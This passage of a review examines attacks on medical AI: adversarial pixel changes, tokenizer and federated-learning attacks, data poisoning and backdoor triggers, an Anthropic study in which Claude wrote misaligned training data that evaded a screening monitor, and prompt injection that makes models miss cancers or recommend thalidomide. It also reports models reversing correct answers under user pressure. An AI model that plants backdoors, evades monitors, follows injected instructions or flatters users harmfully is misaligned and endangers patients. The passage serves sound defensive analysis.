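The attack did not need to be exact. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network still misclassified all of them. The harmful inputs therefore fill a band around the original tracing, and a little interference on the way to the model would not necessarily spoil the attack.

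According to Medical Xpress, the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would need direct access to the device's data and was unlikely to get it. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono and colleagues (2021) instead built a signal generator that injects altered heartbeats into the readings of an ECG sensor, so the tampering happens before any file exists. An attacker would still have to get such a generator close to the patient or the sensor.

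### Structured records

Finlayson and colleagues argued that similar attacks would work on billing codes and medical text, but tested only images. Structured records, which consist of codes, test results and measurements, differ from images in two relevant ways.

First, many entries in a record cannot change by a small amount. A diagnosis code is either present or absent, so the attacker has to search for a few discrete edits, such as adding or removing a code, that change the model's score. An attacker with access to the model can estimate the effect of every possible edit, make the most useful one, and repeat the process.

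Second, a record has far fewer entries than an image. In the weighted-sum model, an aligned change to the image moves the score 388 times as far as a random one, but for a record with 40 entries it moves the score only about 6 times as far. The attacker therefore has to make a few larger changes, which somebody might check, instead of thousands of invisible ones.

A single plausible edit may still be enough. A program might warn of sepsis when a patient's score reaches 3.0, and add 0.02 to the score for every heartbeat per minute above 80. A patient with a heart rate of 112 might have a total score of 3.2. If someone records the heart rate as 100, the score drops to 2.96 and no warning appears. A nurse would not find 100 strange, although the next measurement might undo the attack. This is closer to ordinary falsification than to the image attacks. The attacker mainly uses the model to work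 out which entry to falsify and by how much.

### Why medical images may be easier to attack

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues ran white-box attacks on models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. They found that the attacks needed smaller changes than attacks on everyday photographs.

They offer two reasons. Some medical images are full of fine biological texture, which creates many areas where a small change has a large effect on the loss. More importantly, in their view, developers borrow networks designed to classify huge collections of everyday photographs. These networks are larger than necessary for a medical task with a few possible answers, and the extra capacity makes the loss rise steeply around each image. If the second reason is right, part of the weakness comes from a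 design habit that developers could change.

The same study found that the attacks were easy to detect. The changes spread well beyond the diseased area and left unusual patterns inside the network. A simple detector ranked altered images as more suspicious than clean ones more than 98% of the time. But the four attacks were standard and aimed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could add it to the attack's loss function and try to fool both.

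Finlayson and colleagues point to practical weaknesses too. An attack on a self-driving car has to work in changing light and from different angles, while hospitals take medical images in standard positions with standard settings. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a model with a known flaw might stay in use for years. In 2013, most hospitals still used a disease coding scheme published in 1978.

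### What makes transfer succeed

Most outsiders would have to rely on transfer, so it matters how much they need to know about the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, in which the model looks for breast cancer that has spread. They varied whether the models started from a network trained on everyday photographs or from random weights, whether the target and substitute learned from the same data, and whether the two shared a design.

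Pre-training could make attacks transfer much more successfully, even between models with different designs. The more it improved a model's accuracy, the better the attacks transferred. A likely reason is that models that start from the same weights keep some of the same weaknesses. Developers therefore face a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to these attacks.

The attacks were considerably weaker when the attacker's model was trained on different data from the target's, and weaker still when its design also differed. Earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical images, including one by Finlayson's group, had given the attacker the target's own training data. Their success rates are therefore more relevant to products trained on public images than to those trained on a company's private collection.

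Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid relying only on standard networks and public datasets, and that they keep design details private. This should help against outsiders, but it does nothing against an employee or thief who has the weights, and it makes the product harder for independent researchers to check.

Attacks can also transfer to commercial models. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) used three public models to alter images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, then tested the images on systems that accept both pictures and text. The attack succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5, 17% against Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Against Google's MedGemma, a medical model with public weights, transferred attacks succeeded 37% of the time and white-box attacks more than 80%.

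With 18 cases, a single image changes a model's result by more than five percentage points, so a larger test could easily rank the models differently. The published abstract gives no error rate for the unaltered images, so some of the "successes" may be cancers that the models would have missed anyway. Still, the attackers could not see inside the commercial models, and the substitutes were not copies of them.

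### Attacks on shared components

By 2026 researchers were attacking newer kinds of medical AI. In many of these systems, a *tokenizer* first converts the image into a series of codes. The system may then classify the codes directly, turn them back into an image and classify that, or pass them to a language model that answers questions.

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four tokenizers using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. They measured the damage by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the model ranks every pair wrongly.

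The researchers first limited the change to about one brightness level out of 256. An attack that used the correct diagnosis and the classifier's gradients reduced the AUC to 0.013 or lower in systems that rebuilt the image, but only to between 0.74 and 0.78 in systems that classified the codes directly.

A second attack used only the tokenizer and had nearly the opposite effect. It did the most damage to MedITok, a tokenizer trained on clinical images. The AUC for classifying MedITok's codes fell from 0.919 to 0.239, while the AUC for rebuilt images stayed at 0.923. A developer who tested only one of these routes could wrongly conclude that the tokenizer was safe.

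The second attack is more worrying because the attacker doesn't need to know the diagnosis or have access to the model that comes after the tokenizer, and MedITok's weights are public. The researchers tested it on LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model, using MedITok as the image encoder and changing the images by up to about four brightness levels. Only 1% of the answers remained correct. The model misclassified a healthy retina as having advanced diabetic eye disease and a malignant skin lesion as benign. The test used only 20 images from each of the three collections, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

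Comparison attacks helped explain the result. Random changes of the same maximum size altered 75% of the codes and did no harm. A limited version of the attack altered nearly all the codes but moved the tokenizer's internal values only about half as far, and 98% of the answers survived. A developer who only counted altered codes would therefore have misjudged the danger.

*Federated learning* creates another kind of shared component, a single model that several hospitals train without pooling their patients' images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated five such hospitals using public images and attacked the resulting models with full access to their weights.

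With simple averaging of the hospitals' changes, the model classified 90% of unaltered organ scans correctly. PGD reduced this to 77% with ε at 0.01 and to 49% with ε at 0.05. Accuracy on microscope images of kidney cells fell much further, from 59% to under 4% with ε at 0.01. The smallest image changes are the fairest test, because changes of 0.05 counted as visible in all three image collections under the researchers' own similarity check.

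The damage also depended on how much of the network was retrained. In the main experiments, the researchers retrained only the final layer. When they retrained the whole network, one method of combining the hospitals' changes kept more than 87% accuracy on organ scans even under the strongest attacks. With simple averaging, accuracy was about 5% or less, but that model had evidently failed before it was attacked, because the weakest attacks flipped only around a tenth of its few correct answers.

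In Nussbaum's university article *Secure Yet Fragile* (2026), Ahmed Imteaj, one of the researchers, warned that a weakness at one site could spread to the shared model through training. The evasion tests do not show this, because they appear to alter images given to models that have already finished training. Showing it would require poisoning experiments. Federated learning does clearly give an evasion attacker access to the model, because each hospital holds a working copy of most or all of it. A dishonest employee at one hospital could use that copy to prepare images for use at another.

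### Images made by a generator

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, made their attacks with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator guided by text prompts. They added noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray and had the generator remove the noise. They adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray fooled the classifier, and left the generator and the classifier unchanged.

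For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack reduced one classifier's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39 and another's from 0.76 to 0.56. A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of these images, but for only 73.8% of images from a test covering many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a model that responds to the change is not necessarily making a mistake.

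The researchers did not report results for X-rays rebuilt by the generator without an attack. Rebuilding an X-ray can itself remove detail, so part of the fall in AUC may come from this loss. In the test covering many diseases, the AUC fell to between 0.44 and 0.49, roughly what one would expect if the useful detail had disappeared.

The researchers conclude that their attack is stronger than PGD. But their PGD attack reduced one classifier's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, even with full access to the model. Finlayson's group had reduced the AUC to zero on all three of their tasks with 20 steps of PGD. PGD was probably this weak here because of poor settings or a coding error. A developer who relied on such a weak attack would have concluded that the classifier was almost immune.

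Attacks can also affect decisions other than diagnosis. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that rates how clearly a CT scan shows a faint object. These ratings help hospitals choose the lowest useful dose of radiation. The model misrated up to 75% of the altered scans. The scans showed a plastic test object, so the study does not directly measure the effect on patients.

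### Worst-case changes and ordinary artefacts

Some researchers argue that models may fail in the same way when nobody is attacking them. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested a model that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The model used DenseNet121, a network design common in chest X-ray research. A one-step attack with ε at 0.021 reduced its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. Accuracy fell most on X-rays of healthy patients, from 78% to 42%.

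They then note that JPEG compression, network faults and differences between scanners change pixels by similar amounts. From this they infer that clinical AI may already be in its "adversarial danger zone" during routine use.

This does not follow, because ε limits only the size of the change to each pixel, while the damage depends mostly on the direction. In the weighted-sum example, which uses an image 224 pixels square like Gabriel and Yusuf's, an aligned change of 0.021 per value moves the score by about 3.2, and a random change of the same size moves it by about 0.008. Scanner noise does not depend on the model's slopes, so it is more like the random change.

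The study did not test random noise or real scanner artefacts. Loughzali and colleagues did test random changes, and found them harmless to LLaVA-Med at a size where aligned changes ruined its answers. Yet their paper also ends by suggesting that ordinary artefacts could cause the same failures.

The worry about artefacts is still reasonable. Unlike random noise, compression and scanner differences change edges and textures in regular ways, and a model that relies on them could fail badly. Gabriel and Yusuf may have found a hint of this. When they slightly blurred the attacked images to try to remove the attack, accuracy fell to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three diagnoses. The model may simply be sensitive to blur. They could have checked this by blurring the unaltered images, but they reported no such test.

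The results are also a poor guide to products with this design, which the paper calls "widely deployed". The public dataset contains 85,318 X-rays, but the researchers trained on only 600 and tested on 150. They acknowledge that such a small training set may have caused problems that a commercial model would not have.

### From the laboratory to a hospital

None of these experiments attacked an FDA-authorised device. In almost every case, the researchers attacked a model they had trained themselves or adapted from a public one. Finlayson and colleagues did not tune the training settings of their three models, because the models already performed respectably. A commercial product may reject poor-quality images, resize images in an unknown way or combine several models, and an attack would have to work despite all of these measures. Products that answer questions about images may be even less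 well tested. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of such systems, describes security evaluation as an emerging challenge.

Training a model on public data also helps attackers, because anyone can download the same X-rays and train a good substitute. This is much harder if a company trained its model on private images, but those are not always well guarded. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. An attacker could use such images to train a substitute, but being able to copy an image from a server does not mean being able to replace it with an altered one.

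Nearly all the experiments assume that the attacker can change the file after the scanner has made it but before the model reads it. A clinic that submits its own images has this access, but an outsider would first have to break in. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could avoid touching the file by sticking an adversarial patch on the camera lens. Digital fingerprints taken at capture wouldn't reveal this, since they would match the altered picture. But the researchers pasted their patches into existing image files, and a printed patch might come out blurred, badly lit or in the wrong colours.

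Cost is a much smaller obstacle than access. Gabriel and Yusuf ran their whole study on a MacBook with 16 gigabytes of memory, but independent researchers usually lack a product's weights or permission to send it thousands of altered images. The manufacturer has both, and could run a white-box attack on its own device before selling it.

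## Laboratory tests of poisoned training data and backdoors

Evasion attacks don't change the model, so the attacker has to alter a file for every patient. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may be able to build the error into the model once, and that error would reach every hospital that installs the model. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on general-purpose models, so it is hard to say how easily the same attacks would work on a clinical product.

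### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chest X-rays, of which 10,000 show pneumonia. An attacker takes 300 of the X-rays with pneumonia, pastes a small white square into one corner of each, and changes their labels to "normal".

The other 9,700 X-rays with pneumonia have correct labels, so the model learns what the disease looks like. Early in training, it might give a typical marked X-ray a score of 3, which the logistic function converts to a 95% probability of pneumonia. Because the X-ray is labelled "normal", the loss is large, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Making the model less sensitive to pneumonia in general would worsen its predictions on the 9,700 correctly labelled X-rays. A negative weight on the white square lowers the scores of the marked X-rays without affecting the rest, because no other X-ray has the square.

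That weight grows with each pass through the data until the square takes, say, 6 points off the score. An X-ray showing pneumonia still scores 3 without the square, but with it the score falls to −3, a 5% probability of pneumonia.

The attacker can later hide a patient's pneumonia just by adding the square to the X-ray. This requires no gradients, substitute model or technical skill. In principle, the trigger could be a physical object that shows up on the film, such as a piece of metal taped to the patient's skin. In a language model, the trigger can be a name or an odd phrase.

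### Why ordinary validation misses it

Testing on X-rays from another hospital would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them has the square. Testing on images held back from the same collection can be even more misleading. A random 3,000 of the 100,000 X-rays would include about nine marked ones, all falsely labelled "normal". The backdoored model would classify these as normal, and the developer would count the answers as correct. Only a marked, abnormal X-ray with a correct label would expose the fault.

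Guessing the trigger is not practical either. A black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels can take 512 forms and fits in 49,284 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel image. That makes about 25 million combinations for one very small kind of trigger.

Testers may miss a backdoor even if they try a phrase similar to its trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how often their backdoored language models misbehaved after the trigger, how often they behaved normally without it, and how often they behaved normally after a similar phrase. Successful backdoors scored high on all three measures, so testing with a similar phrase would usually have revealed nothing wrong.

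### Poisoning without a trigger

Crude poisoning lowers accuracy for everyone and is easy to notice, but an attacker can also target one group of patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of lung tumours, and false labels reduce this to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients with tumours. The overall detection rate falls only to 88.5%, which could be mistaken for chance variation. The developer can find this fault without knowing about the attack by reporting results separately for each group, but this check would not detect the white-square backdoor.

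Fraud can have the same effect without anyone intending it. For example, a developer who used the billing codes from the audited maternity cases as labels would train a model to find anaemia in women who did not have it.

### Medical misinformation in training text

In the best-known medical poisoning experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues added AI-written misinformation to the Pile, a public collection of text, including medical papers, for training language models. The team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

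Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the increase was in responses to adversarial prompts, and the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

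TechSpot reports that the researchers kept reducing the share of misinformation in the training data to look for a harmless level, but that more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information when the share was 0.001%. The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

The size of the effect depends on whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points, assuming both figures describe the same test. If it is relative, about 6.7% of answers were already wrong before the attack, and a user would hardly notice the difference. If it is in percentage points, the attack roughly tripled the error rate from about 2%.

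The benchmarks probably did not detect the change because they mostly consist of exam questions, few of which concern vaccines. A model can also select the right option in an exam and still write something false in a free-text answer. Since this attack has no trigger, a tester who asked open questions about vaccines would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, describes how an attacker could get such articles into a real training set. The attacker would hide the text in a web page's code, where visitors cannot see it, and time it to be there when developers' programs collect web pages. The team's example was a fake study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

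NYU Langone also gives GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as examples of models that the team poisoned. This is probably a mistake, since TechSpot quotes the researchers as estimating that an attack on LLaMA 2 *would* require 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

Other researchers have poisoned medical models during *fine-tuning*, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* found that models made harmful recommendations more often as the share of poisoned samples rose. A later version of that work, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), found that poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored about as well on medical benchmarks as clean ones.

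### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, however large its training set is. In one hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a radiology model's training set of one million, or 0.025%. The model begins to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups, and nobody finds out for years. Nobody has carried out this attack, even in a laboratory, and the researchers describe their scenarios as threat models, not documented incidents.

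The claim that dataset size does not matter comes mainly from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produces gibberish.

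The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200.

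They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

These are strong results, but none of them concerns a medical system. The same is true of most of the other evidence that Abtahi and colleagues cite. They list six kinds of health care AI with a number of poisoned samples for each, and their own notes on study conditions show where the numbers come from:

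- The figures for clinical language models come from general text datasets and from experiments with synthetic feedback.
- The figures for federated learning and for scheduling agents come from simulations.
- The figures for standard image networks supposedly come from collections of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets". But the paper cited for them, *BadNets* (2019), used handwritten digits and traffic signs.
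- The figures for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, cite a paper from 2018, more than two years before that design appeared.

An appendix lists further studies, so some of these numbers may have better support than the main text provides.

The hypothetical attack also looks harder than the experiments it is based on. The trigger phrase in Souly's experiments was an arbitrary string that ordinary documents would not contain, so the clean text did not counteract the poisoned documents. In the radiology example, the trigger is membership of a demographic group, and the training set is full of correctly labelled images from that group. If 2,000 of those images showed early lung cancer, the model would learn from 2,000 true labels as well as 250 false ones. It might become somewhat less sensitive for those patients, but it probably would not fail as reliably as a model with a backdoor.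 An attacker could avoid this problem by using a hidden mark as the trigger, but would then have to put the mark on each targeted patient's scan.

The same difference may explain why Alber's group and Souly's group made opposite assumptions about scale. LLaMA 2 had 20 times as much training text as the poisoned model in Alber's vaccine test, so Alber's group assumed that an attacker would need 20 times as many articles. If the number needed is fixed, as Souly's group assumed, 2,000 articles might still be enough. But a larger collection contains more true statements about vaccines, so the share of misinformation may well matter for this kind of attack.

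Other experiments on general models are also evidence against a universal number of poisoned samples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success depended on the share of poisoned data. It worked just as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with twice as many of both. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones were significantly more susceptible.

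A manufacturer therefore can't argue that its training set is too large to poison, and its critics have no good basis for saying that 250 images would be enough. The obvious experiment is to plant a fixed number of marked X-rays in clean collections of increasing size and see when the backdoor stops working.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

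They found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to medical imaging. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the model read a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. The model almost never misread unpatched digits as 7s.

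Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a simplified version, the model predicts the planted behaviour as 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and b is the weight on the trigger. The task counts three times as much because it takes up more of the input. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together and the right answer is 1, so training only requires that 3a + b = 1.

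Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and training tends to favour small weights. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then contributes 0.9 of the prediction and the trigger 0.1, so the trigger has little effect when it appears in a different task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger, and their correct answer is 0, so adding them forces a to be 0 and b to be 1. The trigger then produces the behaviour by itself.

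A company might check outside data by training a small test model on each hospital's contribution separately and accepting the contribution if the model behaves well. A poisoned batch could pass this test and then create a backdoor once the company combined it with the other hospitals' clean images. The clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format, as X-rays from different hospitals do.

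The effect has limits. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and one of the language models learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. The study did not use medical images. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, since the same 5,000 lists had no effect in one training set and created a strong backdoor in another.

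### How poison could reach a clinical model

Many developers train on the same public collections, so one successful change can reach several products. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection for language models. That is 270 times the share of misinformation in Alber's smallest test. Outsiders can't simply edit public X-ray collections as they can Wikipedia, but a contributing hospital could submit false images or labels.

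Abtahi and colleagues note that radiology technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts can add or change records as part of their jobs. They also describe a hypothetical attack that needs no insider. Between 200 and 500 people would book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Each would be paid $100 to $400, for a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. AI note-taking assistants would write the false histories into the records, and the health system would later train its models on them. The researchers give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and know of no precedent. Hundreds of people would also have to keep the scheme secret, and conspirators in ordinary health care fraud often fail to do so.

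In federated learning, the central server never receives the hospitals' images. Suppose 50 hospitals each hold 20,000 images, and one adds 250 poisoned ones. These make up about 0.025% of all the images but more than 1% of that hospital's own. An auditor who could inspect that hospital's data would therefore have a better chance of finding them, but federated learning exists largely to avoid such inspections. A dishonest hospital can also skip the images and send the server weight changes designed to plant a backdoor.

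A developer who builds on a downloaded model inherits whatever its supplier put in it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers edited a public language model to spread misinformation and posted it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts in a language model by editing 1.1% of its weights. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Both attacks change the model directly, so an audit of the training data would not reveal them.

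It is less certain that a backdoor would survive the buyer's own training. In one of Souly's experiments, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and a medical developer usually adds at least one more round of training after that.

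A manufacturer with motives like Practice Fusion's would need none of these routes, because it controls the data, the labels and the tests.

### Training data that passes screening

Developers can screen training data before using it, and they increasingly use another AI model to screen text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works at Anthropic. They asked Claude, the company's language model, to write training data that would make a small research model *misaligned*, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers do not want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

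The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided by letting the attacker practise on a copy of the buyer's monitor. Someone who contributes text to a medical dataset would not normally have such a copy, although an employee of the buyer might. The experiment also aimed at broad misbehaviour, which may be easier to teach through stories than a specific medical error, such as a wrong dose for one drug. Screening X-rays is a different problem, because a monitor can detect a harmful story from its text but can detect a false "normal" label on an X-ray only if it can diagnose the disease.

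## Experiments on medical language models

An attacker has to poison a model before training ends, but prompt injection works on a finished model and may only require a way to get text into its input. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, injection is often the more pressing risk for tools that look up documents or act as agents.

### Why a document can act as an instruction

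Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant to summarise a referral letter. The software joins the developer's instructions, the doctor's request and the letter into one text, splits it into tokens and passes them to the model, which computes a likely continuation from all of them together. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But this priority is only a tendency learned from examples, and nothing in the model prevents a sentence in the letter from having the same effect as one in the instructions.

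Other hospital software can have a firm barrier between commands and data. A well-written pharmacy database receives the two through separate channels, so if someone types a command into the surname field, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it.

Developers can't train a medical model to disregard every instruction in a document, because medical documents are full of legitimate ones. A discharge summary may tell the family doctor to repeat a blood test in a week or stop a drug before surgery. If a model summarized that document without these instructions, its summary would be useless, and a doctor may want an agent to carry them out. The model has to infer from wording and context which instructions belong to its task, and an attacker can imitate both.

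The same problem affects everything the model reads. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, converts both into the same kind of internal numbers, so a few words in the corner of a scan can affect it as a typed sentence would. Text on web pages and in patients' messages can have the same effect. Many tools also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of guidelines or papers and add the best matches to the model's input. Anyone who can edit that collection can influence the model without changing a patient's record.

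### A planted allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman goes home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. According to her discharge summary, she has no known allergies and took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a reaction. Two months later she returns with another chest infection, and the hospital's AI assistant lists a severe penicillin allergy. The doctor therefore chooses another antibiotic, which may work less well or have more side effects.

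An attacker could have caused this in three ways:

- The attacker is the user. A dishonest employee talks the assistant into adding the allergy to its summary, despite rules against adding anything that is not in the record.
- The attacker hides an instruction. The doctor makes an honest request, but the discharge summary contains a sentence addressed to the assistant that tells it to report the allergy.
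- The attacker plants a false fact. The discharge summary lists the allergy in the usual place, and the assistant repeats it.

A filter has some chance of finding the hidden instruction, because discharge summaries don't normally contain text addressed to software. The false fact looks like any genuine entry. The assistant or the doctor could catch it only by noticing that the patient recently took amoxicillin without trouble. If the attacker also deleted the record of that, nothing in the summary would reveal the change. The assistant can't safely ignore unconfirmed allergies either, since some are real and missing one can kill the patient.

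Published figures often combine attacks that instruct the model with attacks that merely persuade it. For example, *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) uses "prompt injection" for any text that an attacker inserts.

### Manipulation by the user

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured system to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. It treats *jailbreaking* as a related attack, in which the user gets around a model's safeguards with role-play, a fictional framing or disguised language. Security testers have manipulated Doctronic, an AI service for patients, from the user's side of the conversation.

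A user can also sway a model just by insisting. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test called EchoBench, in which a confident user asks the model to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. The figure was above 95% for medical models such as LLaVA-Med, partly because some of them failed to follow the instructions at all. Users who posed as senior physicians succeeded most often, and anyone can do this in a text conversation.

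### Instructions hidden in images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. They asked four models to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the written request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Some versions used tiny or faint lettering that a person could easily overlook.

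The table shows the percentage of cancers that each model missed, across 594 attacks in total.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

These attacks needed no gradients and no substitute model, unlike the pixel changes that fool image classifiers. Hiding the text sometimes weakened the attacks. When the lettering was faint, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers, probably because it did not read the instruction. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with hidden text as with obvious text.

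Even without an attack, the models missed so many cancers that no hospital should have used them for this task. Because every image showed a cancer, the study could not test whether an instruction can make a model report disease in a healthy patient, which is what a fraudulent clinic would usually want.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested whether false captions on surgical video could make models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips that showed bleeding, a caption denying it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption claiming there was some reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL, a model with public weights, from 70% to 3%. The main experiment used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as finding a needle or recognising the stage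 of an operation. False text shown throughout the clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Text shown only near the start or end generally reduced accuracy less.

These captions are closer to false facts than to instructions, and surgical screens already display text from medical devices. A caption styled as device information misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as the obvious version, but was less effective against the other models.

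The researchers also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. The caption made these descriptions less accurate too. The researchers take this as evidence that the caption disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final answer. That is possible, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of its internal computation, and the models may have written descriptions to fit the caption.

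### Hidden text in requests for medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in scripted conversations with simulated patients. The researchers ran 12 scenarios three times on each model, both with and without an attack, for 108 conversations of each kind. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. Some of this text promoted a product such as ginseng in terms tailored to the patient's condition. For the most dangerous drugs, the text cited invented studies or guidelines.

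The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with four of the 108 controls (3.7%). Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 69% of the attacked conversations. The paper's results for the two highest levels of harm seem to be swapped, because the number of conversations at each level does not match its list of scenarios. This does not affect the overall figure.

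The team then tried larger models on a single scenario, in which the hidden text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four, while none did so without the attack. Five runs is a small sample, so even five successes show with 95% confidence only that the attack works more than about 55% of the time in that scenario.

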